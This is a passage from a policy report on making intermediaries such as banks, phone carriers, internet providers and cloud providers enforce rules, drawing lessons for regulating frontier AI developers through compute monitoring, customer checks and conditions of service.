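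Others found ways around the rules. Two programs selling pirated software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products while continuing to pirate everyone else's. Pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. The share of drug transactions with a false category code rose from about 10 percent at the start of the study to nearly 70 percent by its last two months. One software seller ran payments through a Spanish car rental agency. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a later talk by McCoy, described rogue payment companies that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

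Violations were also easier to prove in this campaign than they would be under many AI rules, because anyone could do it from outside by placing an order for a few dozen dollars. A regulator can also buy access to an AI model and test its behavior, but that won't show how the developer guards the weights or whether it skipped a safety test.

Many of the spammers' banks were in countries such as Azerbaijan and Latvia, where American officials had little direct authority. But most of the customers' cards came from American banks, so Levchenko and colleagues proposed that the card companies refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. The companies already did this for some online gambling, according to Discover Magazine's *How to Stop Spammers*. A government can use this method against a foreign seller as long as the buyers are in its own country.

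### Sanctions and the largest fines

The United States uses the same leverage on a much larger scale to enforce sanctions. A foreign bank that wants to send dollars usually needs an account at a bank in New York, which must obey American law. If a bank processes payments for a sanctioned country, the US government can fine it or cut it off from dollars. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, more than its profit for the previous year.

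Penalties for weak money-laundering controls are usually smaller. In the largest recent case, TD Bank agreed in October 2024 to pay American authorities about $3 billion. FinCEN's share was nearly all of the $1.3 billion in penalties it imposed in fiscal year 2025. A banking regulator also barred TD's American retail banks from growing, which may have hurt TD more than the fine. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, a record for a securities broker. According to Morrison Foerster, UBS had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case, which suggests that the first fine was too small to change its conduct.

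FinCEN can also isolate a foreign firm without suing it. In October 2025 it cut off the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group from the American financial system. The order bound American banks, so it did not require Huione's agreement.

Sanctioned money still gets through. FinCEN identified about $9 billion in 2024 transactions with possible links to Iranian shadow banking, a network of front companies that move money for the country, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity*. The estimate comes from banks' suspicious activity reports, so it omits transactions the banks missed. It also does not show how much more Iran would have moved without sanctions.

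### Lawful customers who lost their accounts

A bank that fears a penalty can protect itself by dropping a whole category of customers. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies that sent them. Many Somali families lived on that money. The bank earned little from the business and could not easily tell who collected the cash in Somalia. Large banks have withdrawn from parts of the Caribbean and the Pacific for similar reasons.

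Sometimes officials encourage the refusals. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. Its logic was similar to that of the spam studies, since a swindler needs a bank to take money directly from victims' accounts. However, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, had earlier published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included sellers of guns, tobacco and pornography alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks had dropped them under government pressure, a practice critics now call debanking. The regulator withdrew its list in 2014, and the Justice Department told Congress in 2017 that the operation was over.

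How many of those closures resulted from official pressure remains disputed. Banks rarely have to give a reason, and secrecy about suspicious activity reports made many reluctant to say anything. In September 2026 regulators clarified that a bank may tell a customer that a closure relates to suspected fraud if it does not reveal a report.

Payment companies can exclude lawful businesses without a government order. PayPal stopped handling payments for legal adult content in 2003. In July 2025, after a campaign group had pressed payment companies to act, the video game store Steam removed a number of adult games and told developers to obey the rules of its payment processors and card networks. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid its adult games from search. Mastercard then denied requiring any restrictions on games, but Steam's owner, Valve, said that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against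 sales that might damage the brand. Each company could blame another, and the game developers had nobody to appeal to.

Shared blacklists make such exclusions last longer. Mastercard maintains one called MATCH, which lists merchants whose accounts a bank has closed for cause, and GoDaddy says it generally cannot offer its payment service to anyone on the list. Such a list helps with Kraakman's worry that a wrongdoer turned away by one gatekeeper will find another. But one bank's mistake can also lead other companies to refuse an honest merchant.

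Clear instructions can reduce over-enforcement. Cannabis is illegal under federal law but legal in many states, and since 2014 FinCEN has let banks serve cannabis businesses if they file special reports. By 2024, 816 banks and 182 credit unions were filing them, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). In about 80 percent of the reports, the bank notes only that a customer is in the cannabis business, and in about 13 percent it records that it has ended the relationship. Filing the reports is tedious, but a cautious bank can do it instead of refusing the whole industry.

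### What an AI regime would lack

Because banks need a license, their regulators can do more than fine them. Examiners visit regularly, read internal files and can stop a bank from growing, as happened to TD. From 2015 to 2018, they cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised each year for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, mostly minor ones, according to Reg Report. Utilities and insurers also hold licenses, but their regulators have no particular knowledge of AI. Cloud providers, chip sellers and app stores generally do not need a comparable license, so a legislature could give them the same know-your-customer duties as banks without having examiners to check compliance.

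Large fines would be the easiest part of financial regulation to copy, since they only require a statute. The shared standards took decades to develop. AI has no equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, and a developer could move to a country with looser rules without making suppliers elsewhere wary of it. There is also no agreed description of a suspicious training run, and cloud providers have almost no past cases to learn from, whereas banks have many past cases of laundering.

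Like finance, AI is concentrated in a few companies, at least in chips. But a spammer needed a bank for every sale, so closing the account stopped the income at once. A developer that has already bought its chips can keep using them after the seller cuts it off. Cloud service and electricity are closer to banking, because the customer needs them every day.

The customers in these cases also differed from frontier developers. The merchants and money-transfer companies were small compared with their banks, and no bank needed the business of a counterfeit-pill seller to survive. The cases from finance give plenty of evidence that intermediaries will drop weak customers, but much less that they would drop one as valuable as a frontier developer.

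## What does the record of telephone and internet carriers show?

Banks can usually turn customers away, but a telephone company has much less freedom to do so because American law treats it as a common carrier, a business that must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request. The U.S. Code (2011) also requires its charges and practices to be "just and reasonable", and the company generally needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before it stops serving a community. Electric utilities have a similar duty to serve. Internet providers have moved in and out of the common carrier category, and a federal appeals court put them outside it in January 2025.

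Common carriers have a duty to serve, which conflicts with policing customers because a gatekeeper's main power is to refuse service. A phone company that dropped every customer it found suspicious would break that duty, and one that listened to calls to learn more would usually break wiretap law. Legislatures that wanted carriers to help enforce other laws therefore had to write exceptions. Cloud providers and chip sellers have no general duty to serve, so by default they have more freedom to refuse customers.

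### Gambling lines and wiretaps

Congress wrote one such exception in 1961, when bookmakers relied on telephone lines to collect race results and take bets across state borders. Under section 1084(d) of the federal criminal code, a federal, state or local police agency can notify a carrier in writing that a customer is using, or is about to use, a line for illegal gambling information. The carrier must give the customer reasonable notice and then cut off the line. Nobody can win damages from the carrier for complying. The current text on FindLaw keeps the wording of the original act on govinfo. Wisconsin's version, also on FindLaw, extends to public utilities and railroads.

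This rule requires almost no judgment from the carrier. The police identify the violation, and the statute requires the carrier to refuse service and gives it immunity from lawsuits for doing so. In one Delaware case, customers who had lost their phone service sued the telephone company and lost because it had acted on a proper notice. But a carrier has little reason to question a mistaken notice, which leaves the customer to fight it in court. There are no good figures on how much illegal betting the rule prevented, and a bookmaker could presumably get another line in someone else's name.

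The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build their networks so that, when a court authorizes a wiretap, they can isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the government. It does not require them to refuse service to anyone. Under *47 USCA s 1001* and the sections that follow it, carriers must carry out the wiretap unobtrusively and protect the privacy of communications that the order does not cover. Police agencies may not dictate a specific design.

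CALEA makes it easier for the police to investigate a suspect, but they still have to identify the suspect first. It also gives hackers a target. In November 2024, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several American carriers and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. A law that made cloud providers keep detailed records of developers' computing for the government would create a similar target.

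### Removing phone companies from the network

Robocalls, automated calls that usually play a recording, are harder to police than gambling lines because the authorities often do not know who is calling. A call may pass through several companies on its way to a phone, and the caller can fake the number on the screen. The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in 2019, required phone companies to authenticate caller ID on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021. Under the standard they use, STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts uses a digital signature to vouch for the caller's right to use the number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. This helps investigators trace calls, but a scammer who calls from a properly assigned number can also get a valid signature.

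In 2021 the FCC added the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every company that carries voice calls must file a plan there for keeping illegal calls off its network, and phone companies may accept calls directly only from companies in the database. The database holds more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). When the FCC removes a company, the others have two business days to stop taking its calls, except emergency calls. They act as Kraakman's bouncers, since each only has to check a name against a list.

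Removal can take months. The FCC notified the company Belthrough of suspected illegal calls in September 2025, issued an initial order against it in February 2026 and removed it in March. Meanwhile, Belthrough continued to transmit suspected illegal calls from people posing as banks and internet providers, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The rules would have allowed the FCC to finish in about a month.

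The FCC has removed more than 1,400 filings since January 2025. Two orders in August 2025 account for 1,388 of them, and both concerned missing information in the filings, not illegal calls. One order removed 185 companies that had missed a February 2024 deadline for updating their plans, according to TLP's *FCC's Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). Some of the removed companies may have carried few robocalls or none. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) cut off 14 more companies for violating its robocall rules.

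Americans get about as many robocalls as they did five years ago. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, of 52.8 billion calls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The annual total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for those five years, which is roughly as long as the database has existed.

Monthly robocall volume fell steadily from a peak in April 2025 to a low in October, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in November 2025* (2025). But the decline began well before the mass removals in August, and volume rose again in November. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the year's volume was running about 13 percent below the year before. But ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume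 reaches one year high in July* (2026) put the July total at 4.35 billion, about the same as in July 2025, the last month before the removals.

YouMail extrapolates its totals from calls to its own users (Enterprise Security Tech, 2026), and those totals include lawful calls. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49 percent of the July 2026 total. Call volume might also have grown without the FCC's rules. Still, these figures show no large effect from the removals, though one should be visible if it existed.

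The FCC's plausible explanation is that the people behind a removed company can file again under another name. One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The agency is also looking into whether some people keep dummy filings in reserve so that a removed company can quickly resume calling. It has asked for comments on barring individual owners and on requiring each company to get a bank letter of credit. Requiring a letter of credit would make banks screen phone companies, and a removed owner would need a new letter to start again.

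Removal from the database also stops calls from a company's lawful customers. The FCC has proposed requiring removed companies to warn these customers, and has asked whether removal triggers the carrier's duty to get permission before it discontinues service. Five years after the database opened, the agency hasn't settled how its policing fits with the rules of common carriage.

A frontier developer could not start over as cheaply as a small phone company, because it would have to replace thousands of chips or find a new data center. But a supplier that checks only the name on an order could still sell to a banned developer's shell company, so a ban list would need reliable information about who owns each customer.

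### What a supplier has to know or intend

Copyright law gave internet providers a reason to police their customers but did not require them to. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects a provider from liability for its customers' infringement if it meets certain conditions, including having a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) stresses that these conditions are optional. A provider has reason to meet them only if it might otherwise be liable.

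A lawsuit against Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, tested how great that risk was. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox first warned subscribers, then suspended their service, and considered terminating it after 13 notices. It terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or nearly $100,000 per work.

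Cox won *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* in the Supreme Court on March 25, 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is contributorily liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways. It can show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster did when it promoted its software for copying music. Or it can show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough, even if the provider knows which accounts they use and keeps serving them.

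Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but objected to limiting proof of intent to those two routes. Sotomayor would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, where courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. She warned that the majority's rule would let a provider sign up a customer who announced that another company had cut him off for years of piracy, without risking liability. She also said the rule would make the DMCA's protection obsolete because providers would no longer need it. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defenses and does not itself make anyone liable.

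The Supreme Court applied an explicit aiding-and-abetting law in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for letting the terrorist group ISIS use their platforms. The law imposes liability on anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The justices unanimously rejected the claim because liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and the companies had mostly just failed to remove ISIS accounts. The family could not identify a duty to cut off such customers. The Court added that even if the companies had breached such a duty, their distant inaction would not have amounted to aiding and abetting.

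A chip seller's position is closer to that of a gun maker. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's suit against American manufacturers whose guns had reached drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some sales were unlawful, Sotomayor recounts in the Court's Cox decision, but Mexico had not pinpointed any specific criminal transactions that they had assisted.

Under the reasoning in these cases, a cloud provider that kept serving a customer after learning it had skipped a legally required safety test would probably not share liability for the violation. The provider would be more likely to be liable if it had advertised itself as a way to avoid the testing rules or had helped the customer hide the skipped test. The decisions interpret particular federal statutes, so they do not settle every claim, such as negligence under state law. But they make it risky for a government to assume that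 courts will create a duty to refuse known violators.

A government that wants suppliers to act on what they know therefore needs a statute that either creates a duty and a penalty for breaking it or lets an agency do so. Thomas observed that when Congress imposes liability for other people's wrongs, it ordinarily does so expressly. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still define how much knowledge makes a company liable for copyright infringement, or make some of the DMCA's conditions mandatory. A law on AI suppliers would have to make similar choices. Until such a law passes, suppliers risk little by learning about a customer's misconduct, unlike Prodigy in the 1990s, but they also have little legal reason to act on it.

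### Blocking one pirate site or fifty-three

British courts can order an internet provider to block a pirate site without finding that the provider did anything wrong. British law now allows similar orders against other supporting services, such as app stores. The first block came in October 2011, and by April 2015 the orders covered more than 125 sites. The blocks left the pirated films online, and users could still look for another pirate site or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

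Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocking in Britain. Internet providers with about 98 percent of the market blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, in 2012, 19 more video sites in November 2013, and another 53 in November 2014. For the last round, the researchers had records of 24,620 people's web visits over seven months, but for the first two they had only monthly averages for ten groups of users.

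Nearly everyone lost access at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. In simplified form, they estimated

log(visits) = a + b × after + c × after × prior use,

where "after" is 1 once the block is in place and 0 before it, and "prior use" is the number of monthly visits a person used to make to the blocked sites. The term a allows for each person's usual habits, and b captures changes that affected everyone, such as the growth of Netflix. The effect of the block is c. For paid streaming sites in 2014, c was 0.0104. A person who had visited the blocked sites ten times a month therefore made about 11 percent more visits to paid sites than they would have made without the block.

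| | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Up on file-sharing (torrent) sites | Down on file-hosting sites, no fall on torrent sites | Down |
| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Affected users' visits to paid streaming sites | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

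After the 2012 block, pirates went elsewhere, but the two larger rounds of blocking pushed some of them to paid services. Danaher and colleagues think inconvenience drove this shift more than fear of punishment. Fear should have reduced visits to all kinds of pirate sites in 2013, but visits to torrent sites did not fall. Many of the blocked sites were directories of links to files stored on hosting sites, so blocking them made those files harder to find.

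The increase was modest. Affected users averaged only 2.37 visits a month to paid sites after the 2014 block, so it amounts to one extra visit every four to six months. The study followed users for only three months after each round, and some may have found new pirate sites later. The legal alternatives also changed between rounds, along with the number of blocked sites. Netflix had launched in Britain only in January 2012, so The Pirate Bay's users had less to switch to. The research program behind the study receives money from the film industry's trade association, though the researchers report that the association had no control over their work. Danaher and co-authors reached a similar conclusion in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

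Studies elsewhere fit the same pattern. A Dutch block of The Pirate Bay had no lasting effect on total piracy, and after German authorities shut down one popular directory of links, new ones replaced it. But Megaupload stored the pirated files themselves, which take much more work to replace than a list of links, and its shutdown in 2012 raised Hollywood studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent.

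For AI, this suggests that imposing a condition on one cloud provider would mostly move developers to its competitors, while imposing it on all the large providers would make it harder to escape. But the British viewers gave up over a small inconvenience when a Netflix subscription cost less than £10 a month. A developer with billions of dollars at stake would go to far more trouble to find another supplier or build its own data center.

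## What can a cloud provider see, and what can it require?

A developer that rents its chips depends on the cloud provider throughout a training run. The provider owns the machines, measures their use for billing, and can switch them off. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers are therefore suited to four roles in AI regulation: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

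As a securer, a cloud provider protects the developer's weights, algorithms and data from theft. Cloud providers already guard their buildings, update their hardware and keep each customer's work separate. Heim and colleagues thought these measures were enough to stop opportunistic attackers if the customer was also careful, but almost certainly not enough to stop state-backed hackers. A government could set higher standards for data centers that handle frontier models, as the United States does for those that hold health or defense data. Developers want to be secure, so this role creates less conflict between provider and customer than the other three.

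A record keeper stores who its customers are and how much computing they use, and gives that information to the government when the law requires it. A verifier actively checks what customers are doing, for instance whether one that claims to be running a chatbot is training a large model. An enforcer limits or cuts off a customer that has broken a rule. It can slow or stop one job without affecting the rest of the account, so it has milder options than a chip seller that refuses a sale.

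In 2024, cloud providers could already keep records and cut off accounts. Verification was less certain because it depends on what a provider can learn without reading the customer's code and data.

### What billing and hardware data reveal

A cloud provider keeps billing records of chips and hours. It also monitors electricity use and the traffic between machines to keep the system running properly, and some providers measure how busy each chip is. From such data a provider can often infer what kind of job a customer is running, which Heim and colleagues call workload classification. A large training run in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, moved data among them in regular patterns, and exchanged little data with the internet.

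In the procedure the paper outlines, the provider lists the chip configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few. It collects examples of jobs on them and uses the examples to set thresholds or train a classifier. Any customer that wants one of those configurations must then prove its identity and declare what the job is. The provider compares the declaration with its measurements and investigates if they don't match.

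The evidence that this would work is promising but thin. Researchers trained classifiers on data from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster, and the classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in such studies mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and presumably didn't try to disguise them. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

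A customer that wants to hide what it is doing can change the pattern of its job, though this would probably slow its training. The pattern also changes as honest customers adopt better methods. Developers now do more of their training by having a model generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. Generating answers is inference, so training and inference are probably harder to tell apart than they were in 2024.

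### Counting a customer's compute

Providers can also estimate how much computing a customer has done, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, for 90 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the bill would be about $86 million. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision often used for training, so the most the customer could do in 90 days is

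20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

No job keeps every chip fully busy. At 40 percent use, the total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below California's 10^26. The paper's example of a 10^26 run implies a slower chip, at about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, the total would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

From the invoice alone, the provider can calculate only the ceiling of 1.6 × 10^26 operations. The customer would have crossed California's threshold if it had kept the chips more than 64 percent busy. To find out whether it did, the provider needs readings from counters on the chips, or rougher evidence such as power use.

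The provider also has to know whether all the chips worked on one model. The same 6 × 10^25 FLOP could have trained a single model far above the EU's threshold, trained seven smaller models that each fall below it, or answered users' requests for three months. With compute accounting alone, the provider can therefore calculate only the maximum compute that could have gone into any one model. It needs workload classification to learn more.

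### One training run, seven providers

Now suppose the customer divides the work evenly among seven providers. Each sees about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and may not know that this is part of a larger job.

The customer could do this by renting all 20,000 chips from one provider for about 13 days, then copying the half-trained model to the next provider and continuing there. Each provider would see less than 10^25 FLOP in total, but it would also see 20,000 chips working at a rate that reaches 10^25 in about two weeks. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total.

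Or it could rent about 2,900 chips from each provider at the same time, so that each provider would see a much weaker signal. This is difficult because chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and connections between data centers are slower than those inside one. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that large systems had to be trained on chips in the same place. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that newer methods need so little communication that each site's share of a training run can look like ordinary, non-AI computing.

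Either way, somebody has to combine the records. Suppose every provider reported customers who used more than 10^24 FLOP to one regulator, who added up each owner's use. The customer would then need at least 63 providers to stay below the threshold at each one. But a 10^24 threshold would also cover anyone who rents about 320 H100s for 90 days at the same rate of use, and most such customers have nothing to do with frontier AI. Accurate totals would also depend on good identity checks, because the customer could use a different shell company at each provider.

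### What the provider cannot see

Cloud providers generally design their services to avoid keeping or inspecting customers' code and data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that providers therefore could not tell what data a customer had trained on, which model it was running, or whether it had run a particular safety test. A provider with perfect records could tell a regulator that a customer had probably trained a very large model in the spring, but not whether anyone had tested it.

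Confidential computing might change this. Some processors, including the H100, can run a program in a sealed environment that even the machine's owner cannot read, and then produce a signed statement about what ran there. In principle, a developer could prove to a regulator that a specified model got a certain result on a specified test, without handing over the weights. Several organizations were writing software for this in 2024, but nobody had fully validated it in commercial use.

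By September 2026, Ansari found, Google sold confidential computing as a general cloud service, and Nvidia documented it for its newer B200 chips. But none of the four companies in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered it to customers who send requests to AI models through a programming interface. Ansari estimates that adding it would take two to three years. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have offered tools that test a model and report the results, but none of these tools signs the results cryptographically, so an outsider still has to trust whoever reports them.

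Confidential computing can also make oversight harder. It stops the provider from inspecting a developer's workload, so if the developer chooses to prove nothing about that workload, the provider knows less than before. A valid proof can show that a test ran, but not that the test was good or that the developer has no untested model running elsewhere.

### Why inference is harder to attribute

A training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP is a single job for one customer, but inference consists of a huge number of small jobs. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each piece of a word it produces. If it uses 100 billion weights at a time, an answer of 1,000 pieces takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and the compute used in the training run could produce about 300 billion answers.

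Software sends many of these requests automatically. The account often belongs to a company that passes on requests from its own users, whom the provider may never identify. Users can spread their requests over several accounts. Anthropic's published limits allow customers in its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and those in a much higher tier 4,000, so 80 small accounts could send as many as one large one.

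How much a cloud provider sees depends on what it is selling. When a developer rents chips and runs its own model on them, the provider sees little more than how busy the machines are. Amazon and Google also host models and sell access to them, through Bedrock and Vertex AI respectively. In that case, the requests pass through the provider's own systems.

| | Customer rents chips | Provider hosts the model |
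|---|---|---|
| Who is using it? | The account holder, and its owners if the provider checks | The account holder, but often not the end user |
| How much compute? | An estimate from chips, hours and activity | A count of the text processed for each request |
| Which model is running? | Not visible | Known |
| What did the developer train it on? | Not visible | Not visible |
| Did the developer test it for dangers? | Only the developer's word | Only the developer's word |
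| What do users ask it to do? | Not visible | Visible, where contracts and privacy law allow |

Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen are rated deployable, including usage counts, traceable accounts, limits on the rate of requests, filters on a model's output and account suspension. Two more need two or three years of work, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The "deployable" rating is generous, since it means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating.

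The results are worse when Ansari considers whom each mechanism would stop. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against an unsophisticated user, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against an organization with such resources that runs the model itself, because it can use its own machines, which a provider's logs and filters don't cover. Individuals can do the same on a small scale if a model's weights are public and the model fits on their computer.

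### What governments have asked of cloud providers

American policy on cloud customers began as a response to hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could trace them. In January 2021 an executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for providers to also report foreign customers who trained large AI models. It also told companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so the 20,000 chips in the example would not have had to be reported.

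*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, combined the customer checks and the AI reports. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect its name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses. It would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. The provider would have needed a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", and a procedure for refusing or closing accounts when it could not form one. It would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

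Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. If a reseller failed to do so and did not fix the problem, the American provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The AI provision covered any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" with potential uses in cyberattacks. A provider had to report such a transaction within 15 days. The department left the definition of "large" to later rules. A provider that willfully avoided the facts would count as knowing them, which reduced the incentive to stay ignorant. The provision also covered American investors who paid a foreign start-up partly in credits for their own cloud service, if they had reason to believe the start-up would train such a model.

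The proposal had large gaps. It did not require providers to verify American customers, and it exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. A provider that reported a large training run did not have to stop it. The proposal let the department order providers to restrict accounts only over malicious cyber activity, and it gave providers at least 180 days to comply.

Critics focused on the rule's breadth. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the rule's definition of a cloud service could cover almost any website where users type something in. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), warned that foreign customers might lose trust in American providers and said the government had not shown why the rule was necessary. The complaint about breadth seems right,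 at least for AI, because the definition included free trials and services that only relay internet traffic, which are no use for training a frontier model. A rule limited to the largest renters of advanced chips would avoid that problem.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI reports, on January 20, 2025. The national emergency behind the 2021 order continues, according to a March 2026 White House notice, so the customer checks still have a legal basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the rule as not enacted in March 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since.

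California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered American customers too. It would have applied to operators of clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. That generally meant a training run of more than 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to establish the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and repeat these checks each time the customer came back for computing on that scale. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the computing that the customer used to train or run its models. It would not have had to judge whether a model was safe.

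Recent federal measures treat the cloud mainly as an export-control problem. A January 2025 rule on AI exports warned cloud providers that they might be helping customers break the law. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a provider facing that risk should ask whether the customer intends to export the finished model. Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce some of the rule's new requirements (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

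One part of export policy still requires customer checks. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), certain chips can be licensed for export to China only if the final recipient screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a vendor's summary, the House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip controls by renting access to chips.

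These measures all concern access. None requires a cloud provider to ask whether a customer has tested its model, and neither does the EU's AI Act.

### Making a safety test a condition of service

A cloud provider can make a safety test a condition of service without seeing the test. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold computing for a frontier training run until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained any approval the law requires. The regulator would examine the developer's tests, and the provider would only check for the approval, much as phone companies check the robocall database before they accept a call.

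Cloud providers already impose some conditions of their own. According to Ansari, customers must consent to special terms before using certain advanced models through Google's Vertex AI, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

To use this method, a government would need a regulator that issues approvals. The United States would probably also need a new statute, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal apply to dealings with foreigners. Some customers would move to providers in other countries. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their cloud providers. This would work only while the United States and its allies control the supply of those chips.

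Microsoft has had close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have had to Anthropic, which makes these providers less likely to refuse those developers. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose outside scrutiny, a whistleblower program and possibly licenses for the cloud providers. A developer that owns its data centers would be checking its own approval, so the regulator would have to inspect it directly.

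### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft had to investigate a customer without reading its files. On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use, and hired a law firm to investigate. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's defense ministry.

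Smith said Microsoft never accessed the Israeli defence ministry's content, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. The investigators instead used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Twogpedia's *Microsoft Disables Some Services for Israel Ministry of Defence* (2025) reports that the evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's article included how much Azure storage the ministry had used.

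These records gave Microsoft enough evidence to act, but only after journalists had told it what to look for. A large store of films looks much the same from outside as a large store of intercepted calls. A provider with a credible tip about an unreported training run would be better placed, because its records of chip use bear directly on whether the run took place.

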